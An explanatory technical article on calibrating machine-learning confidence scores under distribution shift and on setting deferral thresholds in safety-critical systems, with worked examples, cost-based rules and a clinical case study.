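# Uncertainty estimates in safety-critical machine learning: calibration under anticipated and unanticipated shift

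## What calibrated uncertainty is and why safety-critical systems need it after the data change

An uncertainty estimate is a number that a machine learning model attaches to a prediction to indicate how likely that prediction is to be wrong. Engineers use these estimates in safety-critical systems, whose failure can hurt people or damage property or the environment. A diagnostic program can refer scans with high uncertainty to a radiologist, and an automated car can slow down when it cannot identify an object ahead. Both uses work only if the model assigns high uncertainty to the predictions that are likely to be wrong. Developers can usually achieve this on data like those the model was built on, but it becomes difficult when the data change after deployment.

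Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe two ways such estimates can go wrong. A system may signal doubt about cases it could handle well, which makes it not very useful, or signal no doubt when it is about to fail, which defeats the purpose of having the estimate.

### Confidence, calibration and their measurement

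Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list. For each input, a classifier gives every answer a score, with the scores summing to one, and predicts the answer with the highest score. That score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction being correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80 percent chance of disease should turn out diseased. The probabilities matter even when the predicted label is the same, because a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1 percent chance of disease differently from one with a 30 percent chance, although the program would call neither scan probably diseased.

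Nobody can check calibration on a single prediction. An answer is either right or wrong, as Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, so a confidence of 0.7 misses the outcome by 0.3 or by 0.7 every time. Ten predictions at 0.7, seven of them right, are perfectly calibrated. Measurement therefore begins by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those groups, with each group weighted by its size:

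$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of predictions, B the number of groups, n_b the number of predictions in group b, acc(b) the share of predictions in group b that are correct, and conf(b) the mean confidence of all predictions in group b.

Take a model that makes 1,000 predictions on familiar data and another 1,000 after a shift, with the same spread of confidence both times.

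| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 93% | 80% |
| 300 | 0.80 | 78% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 60% | 50% |

Before the shift, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.018. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.16. Overall accuracy has dropped from about 85 to 71 percent, while mean confidence has stayed at 87 percent. If the system acts on every prediction above 0.9 and refers the rest to a person, it acts on 600 predictions in each period, of which 42 are wrong before the shift and 120 after it. The person receives 400 cases both times, so nobody could tell from the workload that the unreviewed errors have nearly tripled.

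ECE is easy to compute but can be misleading. In Lane's example, 60 percent of cases belong to one class, and a model that predicts that class with 60 percent confidence for every input has an ECE of zero but is useless. Because ECE uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A signed version is negative for an overconfident model, though overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel out. Maximum calibration error uses the worst group instead of the average (0.02 and then 0.20 in the table). Lane suggests that it may suit safety-critical uses best, but warns that it behaves erratically when groups are small. Sample size limits all of these measures. With the better estimators in Lane's review, reliably detecting a calibration error of 10 percent takes at least 500 predictions, and detecting one of 2 percent takes 10,000. An ECE of 0.018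 on 1,000 predictions is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, while an ECE of 0.16 is easy to distinguish.

Because a useless model can score perfectly on ECE, researchers also report proper scoring rules. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) defines a rule as proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. One such rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Suppose scans of a certain kind show disease 70 percent of the time. Reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Overstating the probability as 0.9 or understating it as 0.5 raises the average penalty to 0.25. Log loss, the other common rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the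 correct answer, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Developers train most neural classifiers on log loss, which rewards calibrated scores only on the training data, and the raw scores often mislead. A large network can memorise the training data and then lower its loss further by pushing its scores towards one, which is the usual explanation for overconfidence, according to Lane. Rudner and Toner add a structural reason. If a program that reads handwritten postcodes is given a page with a squashed bug on it, it has no way to answer "none of the above", and its scores for the ten digits must still sum to one. Adding an eleventh option does not solve the problem, because developers have no data that represent everything that might belong under it.

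### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Kinds of shift differ in what stays fixed, which determines what a developer can do about them.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, fog changes the camera image of a pedestrian, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Calibration can survive such a shift, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the exact condition under which it does. Suppose half the predictions at confidence 0.80 come from easy inputs, on which the model is right 90 percent of the time, and half from hard ones, on which it is right 70 percent of the time. The group's accuracy is 80 percent, so it appears perfectly calibrated. If the hard inputs grow to three quarters of the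 group, its accuracy falls to 75 percent, although no individual input has become harder. If the shift had not changed the mix of easy and hard inputs, the group would have stayed calibrated.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content filter trained on posts of which 20 percent were unsafe, then used on a platform where 35 percent are. The odds that any given post is unsafe rise by a factor of about 2.15, so a post that the filter still scores at 0.50 now has a 68 percent chance of being unsafe.

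The relation between input and answer can itself change, which researchers call concept shift. If the platform tightens its rules, a post that was acceptable last year can break them this year, even though its wording is the same. Other inputs have no correct answer on the model's list, such as the bug on the postcode or a chest X-ray showing a disease that did not exist when the developers collected their data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, treat these inputs separately in their experiments because, without a correct answer, they cannot compare confidence with accuracy and can only check whether confidence is suitably low.

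These kinds of shift are hard to tell apart. A hospital can see that its incoming scans look different, but until someone establishes the diagnoses, it won't know whether scans still relate to disease in the same way.

Shifts also differ in whether the developers prepared for them. An anticipated shift is one that they foresaw and could represent in data or assumptions before deployment. An unanticipated shift is one that nobody foresaw, so no data or assumption prepared the model for it. Rudner and Toner imagine a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco, where snow is unlikely, and then used in Boston in winter. If the engineers had planned for Boston, they could have gathered snowy footage, and the problem would have been fairly straightforward to manage. If they had not, the same snow would be an unanticipated shift. A team may also prepare only partially, for example by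 collecting plenty of snowy footage without considering the crust that road salt leaves on a camera lens.

Hospitals faced a large unanticipated shift in early 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case, the program flagged 9 percent of patients a day. Three weeks after, it flagged 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. The study shows how far and how fast an unanticipated event can change a deployed model's output, but it did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so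 the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right.

### The argument for calibration under shift

The case for wanting good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data runs as follows.

1. Some of the system's errors are costly enough to justify a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a cautious default action.
2. Some inputs in use will differ from the training data in ways that nobody listed beforehand.
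3. The model's accuracy may fall on those inputs.
4. A fallback prevents harm only if something triggers it in the cases that need it.
5. In the system at issue, the trigger is the model's own uncertainty estimate.

So the estimate must remain reasonable under shifts for which nobody trained the model.

The argument assumes that the model's confidence triggers the fallback. Writers on the subject often leave this assumption unstated, and it is the easiest one to deny. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, a second sensor that disagrees with the first, or a nurse who notices that the alarm keeps going off could also trigger a fallback. Strictly, the argument establishes only that a system needs some signal that works under unforeseen shift. The model's confidence is the most readily available signal, since it comes with every prediction, and many systems have no other. The argument also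 doesn't establish that the requirement can be met. Rudner and Toner doubt that anyone can guarantee it without unrealistic assumptions about the data.

The claim that unlisted differences will turn up is strongest in what engineers call open worlds, settings such as public roads or hospital wards where new kinds of object, vehicle or disease keep appearing. It is much weaker for a factory robot behind a fence. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a US expert committee, warns that new kinds of things appear even inside a system's operating domain, the conditions under which it is meant to be used.

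The five premises matter in practice because a model's confidence often does not fall when its accuracy does. Gustafsson and Danelljan (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested common methods on eight image datasets where the model had to predict a quantity. The methods were well calibrated without shift, but every one became highly overconfident on many of the shifted sets. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models, 15 of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial images that they degraded step by step, for example with simulated cloud. All 16 got worse as the degradation increased. The same pattern appears in driving, where standard methods for correcting the confidence of 3D object detectors lost most of their benefit on corrupted sensor data (*Query2Uncertainty*, 2026).

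The argument entered the AI safety literature with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues set out five research problems about accidents. They wanted a model trained on one distribution to perform "reasonably" on another, meaning that it should often do well and that there should be a signal when it does badly, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person. Their examples include a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that transcribes noisy ones badly but with high confidence, and a medical classifier that is so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for inspection. They also warned that a learned safety check, such as a component that judges whether a route is clear, can fail silently on unfamiliar input, so that the fallback never starts.

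Three years later, Ovadia and colleagues measured whether models met this demand. They increased the intensity of a shift in steps and recorded whether confidence fell along with accuracy. They concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data, which changed how researchers evaluate uncertainty. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) raised the same concern in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They wrote that human monitors have to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and judged calibration on data unlike the training data to be the greater challenge for that purpose.

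The National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best image classifier it cites, on the ImageNet benchmark of everyday objects, with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly expect of a safety-critical system. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts benchmark images and the other is a requirement on a whole system, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. Designers must therefore meet the target using components that cannot meet it on their own. They can add radar or lidar to a camera, or have the component quantify its uncertainty case by case, provided that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty triggers a countermeasure. For a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee suggests slowing down, moving closer and, at night, turning up the headlights. If the object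 is new and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin.

According to the National Academies committee, a designer must calibrate uncertainty estimates to the distribution of data after deployment. This requirement is hard to meet. A team can approximate that distribution for an anticipated shift, but the data for an unanticipated shift do not exist yet, so no test before deployment can show whether the estimates will be calibrated under it.

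### What "reasonable" can mean

No one can guarantee full calibration under every shift, and some systems do not need it. Weaker conditions are available, and they protect against different problems.

One requirement is that the model should be no more confident than it is accurate within every group of predictions with similar confidence. This tolerates underconfidence but not overconfidence, which suits a setting where a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. But a model can meet this requirement by always reporting low confidence and referring every case for review, so its confidence must also stay high enough on ordinary inputs for the system to be worth running.

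A looser condition requires confidence to fall as accuracy falls, but not to match it. Suppose mean confidence in the worked example had fallen from 87 to 80 percent while accuracy fell from 85 to 71 percent. The model would still be overconfident, but an engineer monitoring mean confidence would have seen that something had changed. Ovadia and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which uncertainty grows as the inputs move away from the training data.

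A still looser condition concerns only ranking, and requires that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the numbers are. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on heavily corrupted photographs as on clean ones, although accuracy had dropped below 25 percent. Lehmann and colleagues, however, found that withholding low-confidence answers did not protect their satellite models from confident errors. Even where ranking survives, it is not enough for a system with a fixed threshold. In the worked example, the ranking is intact after the shift, with accuracies of 80, 60 and 50 percent, but the rule that acts above 0.9 still lets through 120 errors. Ranking helps a team that can review a fixed number of cases a day and wants to see the worst ones first.

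Calibration can also add to reviewers' workload, because it helps a system determine when to stop relying on a model but does not improve the model. If confidence in the example had dropped to match the new accuracies, all 1,000 predictions would have fallen below 0.9 and gone to a person. The estimates would have been right, but the reviewers would have had two and a half times their usual load.

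### Would robustness be a better investment?

A critic might accept all of this and still argue that the effort should go into making models accurate under shift, since a model that gives the right answer in snow doesn't need to warn anyone about snow. Robustness and calibration may also improve together. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. If scale improves both, separate work on uncertainty would seem unnecessary.

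The National Academies define robustness as accurate performance under a known range of disturbances, so the term does not cover unanticipated shifts. Broadening the range helps, but experience with driving models suggests that it is not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that models trained on petabytes of road data still failed in rare situations, and they note that a stop sign can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. More relevant pretraining does not reliably produce good calibration either. Lehmann and colleagues tested several models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, and their overconfidence grew more under shift than that of models pretrained on ordinary photographs. The National Academies also note that a single model built to withstand every change may become so conservative that it performs poorly.

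Greater robustness cannot help when the correct answer is missing from the list of answers a model can give. The best available outcome is then a low confidence score that sends the case to a fallback. *Shifts 2.0* (2022), a collection of datasets for testing models under real shifts, seems right to treat robust generalisation as the ideal and to argue that, because models fall short of it, they should indicate when they fail. The objection still has some force when a team is deciding how to spend a limited budget, because each gain in robustness reduces the number of cases that need a fallback. A team whose model fails on foreseeable snow should fix that before refining its confidence scores.

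### Do confidence scores create false reassurance?

The other objection is that the scores may do harm. A busy doctor who sees "95 percent" may skip the check, even after an unnoticed shift, when the check is most needed. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. It also reports that the sepsis program from the COVID-19 example missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis in an external validation at a large academic centre. Rudner and Toner favour uncertainty estimates but also warn against a false sense of confidence. A model can be highly confident and wrong when its input falls outside what its developers trained and tested it for.

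Removing the confidence scores would not solve the problem, because people also defer to answers without scores, and then they have no reason to double-check any of them. The harm in this objection comes from scores that are too high after a shift, which is what calibration under shift is meant to prevent. The objection is therefore a reason to pursue that goal and to doubt claims that it has been reached.

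Since nobody can show in advance that confidence scores will stay reliable under an unforeseen shift, high confidence should not be enough to switch off other protections. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports the view of Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, that safety-critical systems need redundancy and guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. One way to follow this advice is to add precautions when confidence is low without removing any when it is high. A car would brake for an object its camera system cannot identify, and it would also brake when radar detects an obstacle, even if the camera system gives a high confidence score that the road is clear. This gives up part of the saving that made confidence scores attractive, because a hospital that still has a doctor read every scan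 saves none of the doctor's time.

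## Setting the confidence threshold from the cost of errors

To act on a confidence score, a team must choose a threshold below which a case goes to a person or another fallback. The worked example above used 0.9 without justification. The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the trouble of deferring the case.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$, a deferral costs $C_d$ whatever the case, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. The model should answer only if that is no more than the cost of deferring:

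$$(1-p)\,C_e \le C_d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1-\frac{C_d}{C_e}$$

Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, sets the threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the deferral cost to the error cost. Only this ratio matters, so neither cost needs an absolute value. If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. With the deferral cost set to 1, an answer that is 97 percent likely to be right has an expected cost of 0.6, which is lower than the cost of deferring, while one that is 90 percent likely to be right has an expected cost of 2.

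The rule requires the true probability, but the system only has the model's confidence. In the worked example, 600 predictions had a confidence of 0.95, so under the rule the model would answer them. After the shift, only 80 percent were correct, so each answer cost 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, four times the cost of deferring. Even before the shift, when 93 percent were correct, each answer cost 1.4. Overconfidence of two points was therefore enough to make answering cost more than deferring, and by Lane's figures it takes about 10,000 labelled predictions to detect overconfidence that small reliably. The example is harsh because the whole group is exactly at the threshold.

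For Chow's rule to make the right decision, the model's confidence only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the model should answer either way. A team should therefore check calibration near its threshold first. ECE can be low despite a large calibration gap near the threshold if few predictions have that confidence, and it can be high because of gaps that don't change any decision.

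### What a deferral costs

$C_d$ must include the reviewer's time, any delay, and the reviewer's own mistakes. If the time is worth 0.4 and the reviewer gets 3 percent of cases wrong, a deferral costs 0.4 + 0.03 × 20 = 1, as assumed above. If the deferred cases are also hard for people and the reviewer gets 10 percent of them wrong, a deferral costs 2.4 and the threshold drops to 0.88. $C_d$ should therefore be calculated from the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases rather than on ordinary ones.

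The cost can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, which gives each input its own threshold. For example, a car can slow down with little risk on an empty street, but braking in dense motorway traffic can itself be dangerous.

Some errors cost more than others. Suppose missing a disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and deferring to a doctor costs 1, and let q be the probability of disease. Answering "healthy" costs 100q on average, so the model should give that answer only if q is at most 0.01. Answering "diseased" costs 5(1 − q) on average, so q must be at least 0.80. For values in between, the model should defer. The two answers therefore need different confidence thresholds, 0.99 for "healthy" and 0.80 for "diseased".

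Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study the general version, in which the system estimates the expected loss of each answer and defers when the estimate is too high. For a classifier, it can multiply the loss under each possible correct answer by that answer's probability and add up the results. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a weak classifier whose average loss was 1.30. Probabilities from their strongest network predicted the loss with an average error of 0.28, compared with 1.09 for the best model trained to predict the loss directly. Rescaling the strong network's probabilities with a standard calibration method raised the error to 1.71, so recalibration may not help.

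### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If g(x) is 1 when the model answers input x and 0 when it defers, and ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

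Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if predictions with higher confidence are more often correct. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The worked example has only three confidence levels, so its curve has three points. The last two columns give the total cost of 1,000 cases if an error costs 20 and a deferral costs 1.

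| Model answers at | Coverage | Selective risk before the shift | Selective risk after the shift | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and above | 100% | 14.8% | 29.0% | 2,960 | 5,800 |
| 0.80 and above | 90% | 12.0% | 26.7% | 2,260 | 4,900 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 1,240 | 2,800 |
| Never | 0% | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At these costs the cheapest policy is to defer everything, even before the shift. A calibrated version of the model would have led the team to that policy, because it would have reported 0.93 for its best group and Chow's rule would have sent that group to a person. If an error costs only as much as 10 deferrals, the threshold is 0.9. Using the model then costs less than deferring everything before the shift, with a total of 820, but more afterwards, when the total rises to 1,600.

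### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Many teams cannot say what an error costs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of setting the costs for disengaging a car's autopilot. They propose setting a maximum selective risk instead and answering as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

Every ceiling on risk implies some ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a deferral. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, cite a 2019 proof by Franc and Průša that the two formulations are equivalent. In the table, a ceiling of 12 percent on the average error rate lets the model answer 90 percent of cases before the shift. But the last cases admitted, the 300 at confidence 0.80, have an error rate of 22 percent, and answering them makes sense only if an error is at most about 4.5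 times as bad as a deferral.

The procedure needs a trained classifier, a score for each prediction, a labelled sample that played no part in training, a target risk, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. It then searches for a threshold:

1. Sort the labelled sample by score and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n cases at or above the threshold and the e errors among them.
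3. Calculate an upper limit b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The upper limit is the value of b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is very unlikely to be as high as b. The procedure divides δ by k, the number of thresholds it tries (13 for a sample of 5,000), because each threshold tried is another chance to be misled by luck.

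Low error limits require a lot of data. With δ at 0.001 and a sample of 5,000, the model must answer about 940 cases without error before the formula supports a limit of 1 percent. To support the limit of one in a billion that engineers expect of safety-critical systems, the model would have to answer roughly ten billion cases without error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, where the network was about 93.5 percent accurate, a target error of 1 percent produced a test error of 0.92 percent at 78.6 percent coverage. Coverage was much lower on harder problems, even with a target error of 2 percent. It was 21 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 26 percent on ImageNet with their better network.

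The test errors stayed below the targets, but the reported limits look too low. For the 1 percent target on CIFAR-10, the sample of about 5,000 contained roughly 31 errors among 3,900 answered cases. With these counts, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5 percent, while the paper reports 0.99 percent. A team that uses the method should calculate its own limit.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and all future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A shift breaks that assumption. In the worked example, the threshold of 0.95 gave a selective risk of 7 percent on the old data and 20 percent on the new, and no limit calculated from the old data could have accounted for the increase. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all answered cases, so the rate for one hospital or disease can be much higher.

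### Calibration and ranking

The procedure works with any score, calibrated or not. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask only that the score rank cases well. The procedure estimates the error rate at each threshold from the labelled sample, so the sample has to resemble future data.

A fixed review budget needs only the ranking of cases by confidence and no labelled sample, but it doesn't control the error rate among unreviewed cases. A threshold derived from costs depends on the confidence scores themselves. If a model halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but no score can exceed 0.5, so Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.95 defers every case. Lane's model has the opposite problem, because it gives every input the same confidence, which is calibrated but provides no way to choose which cases to defer.

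Many recalibration methods, which adjust scores after training, cannot improve the ranking of cases. A strictly increasing adjustment keeps the cases in the same order, so the 60 percent with the highest scores are the same cases, with the same errors, and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, it keeps the cases in the same order because confidence depends only on the distance between the two outputs, and dividing every distance by T preserves their order.

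The adjustment has to be increasing in the confidence itself. A correction for label shift is increasing in the probability of disease, but it can still change which predictions are more confident. Suppose two patients have disease probabilities of 0.80 and 0.25, so the model predicts "diseased" for the first with confidence 0.80 and "healthy" for the second with confidence 0.75. If the disease becomes rarer and the odds halve, the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.14. The "healthy" prediction then has the higher confidence, 0.86 compared with 0.67.

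With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence depends on the outputs for all classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a three-class example in which one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At temperature T = 1, the first input has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3 the order reverses, to 0.411 against 0.428. Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between the leading class and the others. This lowers confidence more for the first input, which has two classes moderately far behind the leader, than for the second, whose runner-up was already almost level.

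Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling improved ECE but barely changed selective performance. They warn against histogram binning, which gives every score in a range the same new value. Two cases at 0.91 and 0.98 may both become 0.94, so their scores can no longer be used to decide which to defer first.

### Do good calibration and good deferral conflict?

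In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) argues that calibration and deferral are at odds. In Maganti's view, calibration needs errors spread evenly across confidence levels, while deferral needs them concentrated where uncertainty is high, so having both is "a contradiction except in trivial cases".

Deferring low-confidence cases can reduce errors even when a model's expected calibration error is zero. Suppose a model makes 900 predictions at confidence 0.99, of which 891 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.60, of which 60 are correct. Its calibration error is zero, but it makes 49 errors, 40 of them in the low-confidence group. Deferring those 100 cases lowers the error rate from 4.9 percent overall to 1 percent on the remaining cases.

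Spreading errors evenly doesn't in itself lower ECE, so the argument is mistaken. A calibrated model makes errors more often where its confidence is lower, so deferring the least confident cases of a perfectly calibrated model cannot raise the error rate on the rest. How much deferral lowers that rate depends on how widely the confidence scores vary.

Maganti's own results include a system with both properties, a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, tested on 20 images. One way of measuring its uncertainty was to run it on rotated and mirrored copies of each image and compare the outputs. The averaged probabilities had an ECE of 0.035, and the outputs disagreed more on a randomly chosen wrong pixel than on a randomly chosen correct one 88 percent of the time. A system can use both the averaged probability and the disagreement.

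The study's other findings are more reliable. Temperature scaling did not change the ranking of errors and made ECE slightly worse. The deferral rule also had a large effect. With uncertainty from the rotated and mirrored copies, a single threshold for all images deferred 13 percent of pixels and cut the error rate on the rest by 55 percent, while deferring the most uncertain quarter of each image cut it by 80 percent. No deferral rule based on uncertainty catches a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background, and Maganti considers these the most important errors in retinal screening.

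### A test on intensive-care patients

Selective prediction can also appear to make a model worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested it on intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, using the public MIMIC datasets. Five models predicted which of 25 conditions each patient had. One used health records, one used chest X-rays, and three combined the two. For each condition, the researchers withheld the most uncertain predictions and measured performance on the rest, averaging over many thresholds.

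The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Another measure, AUPRC, is higher when a model finds patients with the condition without raising many false alarms. Both should rise as uncertain cases are removed, but both fell for MedFuse, the best-performing combined model.

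| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, selective | AUPRC, all patients | AUPRC, selective | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 | 1.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 9.4% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 | 2.1% |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 2.0% |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.447 | 0.532 | 4.9% |

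The averages hide large differences between conditions. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, MedFuse's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560. For disorders of lipid metabolism, which are much more common, it rose from 0.696 to 0.766. ECE for cerebrovascular disease was only 0.9 percent, so it did not indicate the drop in AUROC. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the selective averages but worsened ECE, although the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

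Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration that varies by condition and mainly affects patients who have the condition. MedFuse's ECE averaged 49 percent for these patients and 9 percent for patients without the condition. Conditions with a higher ECE among the patients who had them also had worse selective performance.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation sorts patients by their true diagnosis, which isn't available when the model makes its prediction. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score badly on it. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patients have a 2 percent chance of a disease and the other 100 have a 40 percent chance, a model that reports exactly those figures has an ECE of zero. Yet among the 58 patients who have the disease, the model gave 18 a probability of 0.02 and 40 a probability of 0.40, so the "error" for that group is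 72 percent. For healthy patients it is 4 percent.

The same example shows that AUROC can fall even when deferral reduces errors. The model predicts "healthy" for everyone and is wrong about 5.8 percent of patients. It is least certain about the 100 patients at 40 percent, and deferring them reduces the error rate on the rest to 2 percent. But the remaining 900 all have the same score, so AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.50. When a disease is rare, the patients the model is least certain about are mostly those at highest risk, so deferring them leaves little difference in risk by which to rank the others. Pugnana and Ruggieri prove that which cases to withhold to raise AUROC depends on the cases' rank and on how common each class is. In this example, their method would keep the 100 uncertain patients.

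MedFuse's results fit this explanation. AUROC rose under selective prediction for all nine conditions that affected more than 23 percent of the training cases, and fell for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. Temperature scaling left the result unchanged, as expected, because each condition is a yes-or-no question and scaling cannot change how patients are ranked. These results don't rule out miscalibration. For a rare condition, ECE is computed mostly from patients with scores near zero, so serious errors among the few with high scores could barely change it. To find those errors, a hospital would need to check calibration for each condition among patients with similar predicted risk, and count the errors among the patients for whom the model makes a prediction.

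The deferral rule in the example has a low error rate, but that isn't enough to make it safe, because the model still declares 18 sick patients healthy. If missing a disease is as bad as 100 deferrals, a "healthy" answer for a patient at 2 percent risk is as bad as 2 deferrals on average, so all 1,000 patients should see a doctor. The study's data came from the same hospital as the training data, so it doesn't show what a shift would do.

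### What separates real systems from the ideal

AUROC is a poor guide to whether deferral works. A better test, from Rabanser and Papernot, compares the model with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If overall accuracy is a, the ideal model makes no errors up to coverage a, and beyond that its accuracy at coverage c is a/c. In the worked example, the ideal model is 100 percent accurate at 60 percent coverage. The actual model is 93 percent accurate there before the shift and 80 percent after it, so the gap grows from 7 points to 20.

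They show that five sources of error together account for the gap:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, so that no model could be sure of the answer.
- The model may be too simple for the task.
- Its scores may rank cases in the wrong order.
- A finite test sample makes both the threshold and the measured accuracy imprecise.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the data may shift.

The first source prevents any real system from closing the gap entirely. The others have different remedies, so it is useful to find out which one contributes most. In experiments on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to the ideal than small ones. Among methods for improving the scores, averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changes the order of cases. The gap widened as the images were corrupted more severely.

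The sampling error also affects staffing. If a team sets a threshold for 60 percent coverage using 1,000 cases, the standard error of the actual coverage is about 1.5 percentage points. In a hospital with 1,000 scans a day, reviewers who expect 400 scans could easily receive 370 or 430, even without a shift.

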